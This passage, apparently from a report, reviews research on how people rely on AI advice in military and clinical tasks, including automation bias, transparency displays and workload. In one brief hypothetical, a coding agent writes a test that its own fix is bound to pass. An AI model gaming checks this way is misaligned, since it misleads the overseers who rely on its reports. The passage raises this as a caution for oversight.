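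In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, participants had little ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, made up of 20.8% in which it was right and 9.7% in which it was wrong. They therefore overrode about 28% of correct advice (*f* ≈ 0.28) and 39% of incorrect advice (*d* ≈ 0.39). The ratio of *d* to *f* was 1.4, and they needed at least 3 to match the AI's accuracy. Even if every override of a wrong answer had produced the right one, their final accuracy would have been about 64%. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but did not make them better at telling when it was right. In one condition they accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice, and in another they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%.

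When there are more than two options, *d* should count only the errors that the operator both catches and corrects, because she may notice that "tank" is wrong and replace it with "truck" when the vehicle is a bus. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but differences in how much harm they do can change whether her check is worthwhile. At 90% accuracy, the operator in the example repairs 40 labels and spoils 45. Her check is still worth having if most of the repairs save friendly vehicles that the aid had marked as hostile, most of the spoiled labels let a hostile vehicle pass, and firing on a friendly vehicle is at least twice as bad as letting a hostile one go. A check can also do harm overall even when it repairs more labels than it spoils. This can happen in missile defence, where wrongly dismissing a real missile may be worse than several false alarms. With the 60% accurate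 aid, the operator repairs 160 labels and spoils 30, but she does harm overall if each spoiled label does more than about five times as much harm as each repair prevents.

### Following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adult members of the public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or entirely hidden. A supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and the respondent could keep the original answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the teammate as an AI or a human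 analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct. In a control condition, respondents received no advice.

Respondents switched in 23% of the trials with advice. How often they switched after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete novices avoid AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know more recognise its limits.

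That explanation may be right, but switching is not always a mistake. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following advice, and may reasonably follow an adviser that the researchers describe as thoroughly tested. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice in 18% of trials, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The curve therefore shows who defers to an AI, but it is weaker evidence of who is wrong to defer.

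Wrong advice misleads even radiologists, who know their task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which let the radiologists form a good opinion of the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column below is calculated by assuming that the accuracy rates apply to those 40, of which the system got 70% right.

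| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Inexperienced radiologists got about a fifth of cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, and about a fifth right when it was wrong. Experience made little difference when the AI was right but a large difference when it was wrong. By the formula, only the very experienced group did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and only by one point.

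The experiment compared images with correct AI suggestions to images with incorrect ones, rather than reading with and without AI, so differences between the images may explain some of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI system was simulated and cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to clinical practice.

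In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. They read the mammograms unaided first and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the full paper of July 2026, gives the results for 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also fixated on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

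The AI's false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. In 14 cases without cancer where the AI had marked something as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. One reason may be that a reader can examine the spot an alarm marks and dismiss it, whereas a missing alarm gives her nothing to examine. The officer whose minesweeper reports a clear channel would also have nothing to examine.

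Less experienced readers do seem to be misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. These figures are rough, with only 30 readings per group. Together with the mammography results, they suggest that expertise protects radiologists better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses, but nobody has yet tested that comparison in a large enough study.

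Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the researchers made the AI's advice wrong, radiologists who saw it first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the image first, they gave up a correct answer for the wrong advice in 33.9%. Among those who saw the advice first, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%.

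Opacity probably makes these problems worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. A radiologist can check the output against the image, but an operator who receives a label without the sensor data has to accept it or override it on a hunch.

### Physicians and language models

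Language models give physicians advice in fluent prose about an entire case, rather than a mark on an image. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When the physician and the model disagreed and the model was right, the physician took its advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 64.6% of the time and gave up a correct answer in about one case in three. The 64.6% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. For accuracy to rise by nearly 12 points at these rates, physicians must have received useful corrections more often than misleading ones. A model that was wrong more often could have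 lowered their accuracy even if they had responded to its advice in the same way. A supporting citation made physicians much more likely to adopt correct advice but much less likely to resist incorrect advice, so it too seemed to increase trust generally.

In a randomized trial from 2024, physicians gained little from a language model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the model. Those with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have distrusted the model, asked it the wrong questions or read its answers too quickly, but the scores are not enough to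 tell which. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomized trial found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians are also trained in AI or work with the model collaboratively to reach a diagnosis.

Evidence from clinics is less alarming about over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help. If physicians had been copying the chatbot's assessments, a classifier should have told the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against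 automation bias, because a physician who accepts one wrong diagnosis can write a note that looks like any other.

### Rejecting right advice after a visible error

Under-reliance has received less attention than over-reliance in these experiments, although the formula treats the two as equally important. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research which found that people distrust AI more after a system fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Whether this is an overreaction depends on what the error reveals about the system.

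Suppose an aid has been right in 90 of its last 100 outputs and then makes a conspicuous mistake. Its accuracy falls only to 89.1% (90 of 101), so the operator's trust should barely change if nothing else has. If she responds by reversing 30% of its labels at random, their combined accuracy drops to about 66%. A single conspicuous error can therefore reduce accuracy far more through the operator's reaction than through its direct effect.

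Sometimes one error should change an operator's behaviour a lot. If the aid mislabels a vehicle partly covered by a camouflage net, she has reason to doubt its labels for every netted vehicle, but not for the rest. An error the day after a software update may mean that the aid's past record no longer applies. The inspector in Bansal's experiment who learned to override the AI on small circles reacted correctly. An operator of an opaque system often cannot tell which kind of error she has seen. General distrust is then understandable, but it leads her to disregard the system even in cases where it performs well.

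Operators also notice a biased sample of the AI's errors. Anyone can see the mistake when a clearly visible bus is labeled "tank", but a wrong label on a distant, blurred vehicle may go unnoticed. An operator who judges the aid by the errors she can see will trust it too little on easy cases, where she can correct it anyway, and perhaps too much on hard ones.

### Against the better of the two alone

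Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human-AI combinations with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This is a harder test than the one used in many experiments, which only compare people with AI to people without it. They extracted 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals, with a correction for small samples.

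On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). For the tasks in these experiments, then, someone who knew beforehand which was better could on average have improved results by using it alone.

The effect of combining a human with an AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with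 the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which in the formula means a higher *d* for a given *f*. This also fits the radiologists, because only the very experienced ones' judgement added anything to the suggestions. This explanation implies that a human check is least useful where the AI most outperforms the person, which is also where a buyer has the strongest reason to install the AI.

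The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. The combination performed worse when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and better when they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the poor average mainly reflects that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. Across all the experiments, effects varied so much that the overall average is a poor predictor for any particular system.

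The comparison may be slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because picking the better of two measured averages favours whichever one was higher by chance in that sample. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that average accuracy can hide what matters most in fields such as radiology, where a person may be worth including if she prevents a few rare, disastrous errors. The experiments they cover end in June 2023, before most professionals had used a language model at work. Current models outperform people on more tasks than the systems in those experiments did, so the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was stronger may now apply to more jobs.

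### From volunteers to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public on the grounds that relatively junior military personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from other people at the task. Kahn and colleagues later found a reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

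In the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer by eye, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI estimated the rates at 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the AI had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two.

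Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not capture everything associated with skill at the task. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with language models in that time.

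The cadets' advantage did not seem to extend to accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, meaning that the person rejected correct advice. These figures seem too high, because if about half of the advice was correct, as the random assignment implies, both groups would have rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. It seems more likely that the count includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI. The researchers also say that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer.

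In experiments on a single task, expertise has repeatedly made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it has not made them immune. The British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how much combining human and AI helped or hurt, but they compared groups across very different tasks. Their result therefore does not rule out a difference or contradict the cadet results.

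Experiments also present errors far more often than most deployed systems would. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in 12 of 40 mammograms for Dratsch's radiologists and in nearly half of the 60 cases in the British study. A crew whose aid errs once in 200 outputs may work for days without seeing a mistake, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that this would make them less likely to catch the next one. But a crew usually has other sensors, colleagues to ask and a good reason to care about the result, all of which a volunteer with seven seconds and a drawing of an aircraft lacks. Because these differences have opposite effects, a tester cannot assume that a particular crew will catch more or fewer errors than participants in the laboratory did.

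Standing orders make it even harder to generalise from the cadets to real crews. The cadets decided for themselves how much to rely on the adviser, whereas the Army had trained the Patriot crews to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the organisation's, and an experiment on individuals will miss it. They propose laboratory experiments with whole teams to look for such errors.

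## Do explanations help operators?

An operator can improve on an AI aid by checking its outputs only if she can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, which designers often hope will give her that ability, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But that result averages over quite different displays, and some of them do seem to help.

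A planning aid might propose sending a drone to watch a harbour at night. It could show its state and plan by putting the drone's position, fuel and route on a map, so the operator can notice that the route crosses a closed area even if she never learns why the aid chose that route. It could show its uncertainty by giving a range of arrival times, so she knows to check the plan more carefully but not which part to check. An explanation would give a reason for the choice, for example that a nearer drone has no night camera.

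People may follow a recommendation with or without an explanation, so researchers have to separate the two to learn what the explanation contributes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes doing this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. Many experiments instead compare whole displays.

### Three levels of transparency

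The best-known scheme for deciding what to display comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out three levels of information an agent should show, to support the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are. An operator does not always need all three levels. If she is short of time, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough.

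Chen and colleagues apply the levels to IMPACT, a Pentagon project in which one person supervises a mix of uncrewed vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, and the software chooses the vehicles and their routes. Suppose the operator asks for a bridge to be watched, and the software picks a drone 12 kilometres away although another is 4 kilometres away.

At level 1, the map shows the drone's route, task, fuel, speed and altitude, along with the weather and known threats. The operator knows the software's plan, but the choice of drone looks like a mistake to her.

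Level 2 clears this up by using the size of each drone's icon to show how soon it could arrive and the icon's opacity to show how well it suits the task. The nearer drone appears large but faint, because it would arrive first but lacks the sensor the task requires. A block chart of the chosen drone's fuel shows how much the plan would use and whether that would take the fuel below the line at which the drone must refuel.

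At level 3, a timeline shows when the drone will finish, and a wide margin around part of its projected path marks where the prediction is uncertain. A colour-coded list rates the information the plan is based on. The weather entry is red because the report is six hours old, so the operator radios a unit near the bridge, hears that fog has come down, and rejects the plan.

Knowing about the old weather report helped her because she could do something about it. If she had been told only that the plan had an 80% chance of success, she would not have known whom to call.

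People also misjudge probabilities, and displays have to allow for this. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Expressed as odds, the same change is from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities and training operators to interpret extreme values, though they acknowledge that research has not settled which form is best. In one experiment they cite, on automated air traffic control, drawing the limits of uncertainty around speed and heading worked better than giving a single probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

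### Operators managing several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels with students who played the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight that also included its projections and their uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

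Students performed better with each added level of transparency. They were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones when they had all three levels. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. Earlier experiments had found drawbacks to transparency. In one reported by Helldin and colleagues in 2014, people using an automated target classifier identified more targets correctly when they could see its sensor accuracy and uncertainty, but they decided more slowly and their workload rose.

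Two features of the experiment favoured transparency. First, the agent was right in only five missions out of eight, so an operator could improve on it without being especially discerning. By the formula for combined accuracy, she had to reject wrong plans at more than 1.67 times the rate at which she rejected right ones, assuming that she then chose a good plan. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, that ratio would have to exceed nine. Second, the students could have information that the agent lacked. If a display shows that the agent is avoiding a road because of a reported minefield, and the operator has read that engineers cleared it that morning, she knows why the plan is wrong. An operator without such information cannot use the agent's reasoning in this way.

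In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface. They began with a display that already included reasoning, then added projections, and finally uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond, unlike in the earlier experiment.

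Results for a simulated robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies were more mixed. Each participant used four different displays in turn while watching for threats and keeping track of the robot. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when they saw its projections along with its reasons than when they saw the reasons alone, perhaps because the expected arrival time or fuel use made the reasons easier to interpret. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. The display accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in how well participants understood the robot.

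### A reason that reduced performance

Adding detail to a good reason can cancel its benefit. In a study by Wright, Chen and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

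When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the reason also included the time of the weather report, they did about as badly as people given no reason. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened. Knowing the report's age helped the operator at the bridge because she could call someone, but the convoy's operators had several other tasks and had to guess.

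In a further experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer helped in general. People who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did well with them, while those more prone to it tended to do worse. Reasons probably help operators less when they can already compare the options.

The participants reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they performed worse, so designers choosing a display by these trust ratings would have rejected the best one. Chen and colleagues had warned that trust should not necessarily increase with transparency, because a display that reveals that an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it. Mercado's students trusted the agent more as transparency increased, even though it was wrong equally often at each level. That could be a good sign if they had learned that the display would show them when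 to doubt the agent. The evidence for this is their correct acceptances and rejections, rather than the rise in trust itself.

Wright, Chen and Michael Barnes, who helped run the convoy experiments, also helped devise the three levels, so results from elsewhere matter. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), an experiment with Australian funding, found that higher transparency helped people use an automated aid more accurately and decide faster, and lowered the workload they reported. Feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not improve their accuracy.

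In a 2023 University of Toronto thesis on automation transparency, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not rule out an effect, because ten studies are few and "transparency" can mean showing operators a fuel gauge, a probability or a paragraph of reasons. But a buyer cannot assume that a more transparent interface will help a crew just because one did in Mercado's experiment.

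### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when they can read the whole model, as they should if opacity is the main reason they miss them. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

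The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results. Some participants saw a version that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others a version that used eight features. Within each group, half could see the multipliers and half saw a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation varied. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

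In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple, readable model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than the other participants followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

The last two of the twelve apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's multipliers corrected these errors less than people who saw a black box did.

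A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model adds $300,000 for each bathroom. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it adds $900,000, and someone using the readable model can see the multiplier and confirm the arithmetic. She may mistake this for a check on the price, but it only shows that the model followed its rule. It doesn't help her judge whether a buyer would pay $300,000 more for a third bathroom.

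The researchers attribute the readable model's disadvantage to information overload, and their fourth experiment supports this. When they added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared, even though the note did not explain how the model worked. A warning that a case is unlike the training data may therefore be more useful to an operator than an explanation of the model's reasoning. Designers can provide such a warning for a black box too, but it would not reveal the scattered failures that a learned model can have on ordinary-looking inputs.

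Asking people to decide first may also help. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model and again afterwards, and those with the readable model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people were more likely to notice the odd number of bathrooms before all the detail appeared. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. The result also differs from that of Pesapane's experiment, in which radiologists gave up correct answers almost as often when they had read the image first. This may be because an extra bathroom is easy to spot, while even a specialist can be unsure about a faint shadow on a mammogram.

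### Explanations that persuade

In the apartment experiments, a readable model did not make people follow its advice more, but explanations of individual answers often have that effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three kinds of task and an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

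Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier experiments reported that explanations improved accuracy only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the two together. The formula shows why that matters. Suppose explanations make an operator more accepting in general, so that she wrongly reverses 5% of correct labels instead of 10%, but corrects only 20% of wrong ones instead of 40%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their combined accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%, but if it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. She is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones in either case. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore show a gain when explanations have only made the operator more accepting, so a test of explanations has to report the catch rate (the share of wrong labels she corrects) separately.

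Explanations are also of limited use when the AI misses something. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* summarises an experiment in which people looked for cancer in mammograms with a computer aid. They missed fewer cancers with a more accurate aid, but making the aid more transparent had no effect on misses. An aid's explanations usually cover only the spots it marks, not the tumours it overlooks. A display of how well the aid had searched each area might help more, as a chart of the searched seabed would help the officer with the minesweeper.

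### What the operator can check, and how fast

Most of the displays that worked gave operators something they could check against facts from outside the AI. Mercado's students could compare the agent's assumptions with the commander's intent. A convoy operator who read "dense fog ahead" had a specific claim about the road to check. By contrast, the multipliers in the apartment model and the explanations in Bansal and Wu's tasks described or justified an answer, and people who could not judge the answer beforehand often still could not after seeing them.

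This reading fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly. The successes mostly come from planning tasks in simulators and the failures from classification or estimation tasks done online, so another difference between the tasks could explain part of the contrast. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also concludes that which kind of support works depends on the task. The apartment experiments show that a checkable fact is not enough, because every participant could see the number of bedrooms and many still overlooked it.

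Designers can still apply the distinction. When a target-recognition aid labels a vehicle "tank", a heat map shows which pixels influenced the label. Seeing the vehicle's outline highlighted may reassure an operator, but the aid could have used the right pixels and still mistaken a self-propelled gun for a tank. Showing the original image next to a few reference pictures of both vehicles lets her look for the differences herself, although it doesn't explain the aid's reasoning.

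The operator also needs time to look. If each explanation takes eight seconds to read, forty images take more than five extra minutes. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, she spends nearly all of that time reading reasons for correct labels. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in total. A statement that the track met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile would have confirmed what the symbol already showed. A note that a descending aircraft could meet the same criteria would have taken no longer to read and might have changed the decision, but someone would have had to discover this beforehand.

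### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, so it matters more whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined more and less persuasive explanations that a language model wrote for an AI's predictions. The explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People relied on the predictions more, and their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable, which could matter as much as accuracy when time is short.

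These results resemble those of Bansal and Wu six years earlier. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older explanations, which listed influential features or rules, often improved decisions no more than the AI's prediction did alone. Explanations written in better prose appear to have the same limitation.

Citations also did not help physicians resist a language model's wrong advice when they used it to answer clinical questions, although a citation can in principle be checked. A citation makes an answer look verified whether or not anyone opens the source. A hospital could show the relevant passage beside each claim so that physicians can check it quickly without searching the source.

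Many language models also display their reasoning before an answer, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the output. An operator can still check the claims in it. If a model recommends a lower dose "because the patient's kidney function is reduced", a physician can look up the laboratory result. If the result is normal, she has found an error, regardless of how the model reached its answer. A general statement that the model has weighed the risks carefully gives her much less to check.

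A model's stated confidence helps an operator decide which answers to check only if it varies with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and attaches "75% sure" to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average but gives her no way to choose among the answers. Now suppose a second model also gets 75 right, but attaches 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 are right. An operator who checks only those 40 answers will cover 22 of the 25 errors. A buyer who is told only that a model's confidence is "well calibrated" cannot tell which of these two models it resembles. Testers can find out by grouping the answers by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. They need to repeat the count for the kinds of question the operators will ask.

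The most useful thing a language-model agent can show its operator may be a test result. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can read an explanation of why the fix should work, or she can look at a test that failed before the change and passes after it. The test is better evidence if she wrote it or at least read it, because the agent could otherwise have written one that its fix was bound to pass.

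### Interpretable models or well-tested ones?

Some researchers conclude that people who make high-stakes decisions should have models they can read, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple, transparent models were as accurate as complex ones. In such cases, a buyer gains no accuracy by accepting an opaque model. An explanation added afterwards is often a simple approximation that holds only for cases similar to the one it explains, and it can leave out a feature that causes trouble in the next case. Outsiders can also find and describe faults in a readable rule, as the Royal Air Force's inquiry did with Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles.

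Others hold that thorough testing and experience can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody understands. Wood argues that technical fixes cannot remove all opacity, because an AI system has to adapt to its surroundings with incomplete knowledge. He concludes that people must also build trust through training and use, as a handler does with a dog. The argument from adaptation is weaker for the many fielded models that do not change between updates. These models are still opaque because they are complex, and there may be no simple model that is equally accurate at tasks such as recognising vehicles in photographs.

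The apartment experiments are evidence against a common argument for interpretable models, that operators will use their understanding to catch errors. Participants understood the simple model better but caught fewer of its large errors. Interpretability may still help people other than the operator. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator asking why a bank refused a loan has different needs from an engineer fixing a model or a manager using one. An engineer who sees that the model adds the same amount for every bathroom could foresee its errors on three-bathroom apartments before any buyer encountered them, and could write the warning that helped participants in the fourth experiment.

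Relying on tests also has a weakness, because good results at two points guarantee little about a learned model's performance between them. Testers can bound the errors of a simple model much more tightly. This is a strong reason to choose a readable model for high-stakes work when it is about as accurate as an opaque one, even if its operators never look at the multipliers. When the readable model is clearly less accurate, the buyer has to weigh its foreseeable errors against the opaque model's fewer but unforeseeable ones. The choice will depend on whether operators have their own way to catch errors.

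## Does AI reduce the operator's workload?

When a machine takes over a task, someone usually has to monitor the machine, check its output and coordinate it with the rest of the work. These duties can take as much effort as the original task, so AI may not free up the operator's time and attention as buyers often expect. Even an operator who has her own way to catch the AI's errors may then lack the time or attention to use it.

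Too much work and too little can both harm performance. An overloaded operator postpones some tasks and shortens others. Her checks are the easiest to shorten because nothing visible happens when she skips one. An underloaded operator has time to check, but her attention drifts and she loses track of what the system is doing.

Automation can give an operator too little work and too much in the same shift. Suppose an operator who runs a process by hand is busy for half of an eight-hour shift, with the work spread evenly. After automation, she is busy only 10% of the time, except for ten minutes when the system fails. In those ten minutes, she has one and a half times as much work as she can handle. Her average load has dropped from 50% to about 13%. A buyer who compares the averages will conclude that the system has eased her workload, although she now can't keep up when the system fails.

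### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, describes how automation can make an operator's job harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. Operators may end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and losing the easy parts of the job can make the hard parts harder.

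Plant operators who controlled a process by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions they had already made, took time to build. A person who has only been monitoring has no such picture when an alarm sounds, so she has very little information to go on if she must act quickly. Her manual skills may also have faded. Since something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, Bainbridge argues that she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

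Bainbridge called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that was installed because it weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster. The operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Checking can also cost more time than the machine saves. Let *m* be the time an operator needs to do a task herself, *c* the time she needs to check the machine's answer, and *r* the share of answers that she rejects and redoes. With the machine, each task takes her *c* + *rm* on average, so she saves time only if

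*c* < (1 − *r*)*m*

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to identify a vehicle in an image and 20 seconds to check the AI's label. If she redoes one label in five, each vehicle takes her 26 seconds on average, which saves her 4 seconds. If she redoes two in five, each takes 32 seconds, which is 2 seconds longer than working without the AI. When the AI shows her a label without the image, she has to find and study the image herself, so checking the label takes at least as long as identifying the vehicle unaided. She then saves time only if she stops checking. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload.

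Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Engineers could do this with the controllers of 1983 because they had written the rules themselves, but they often cannot do it with a learned model.

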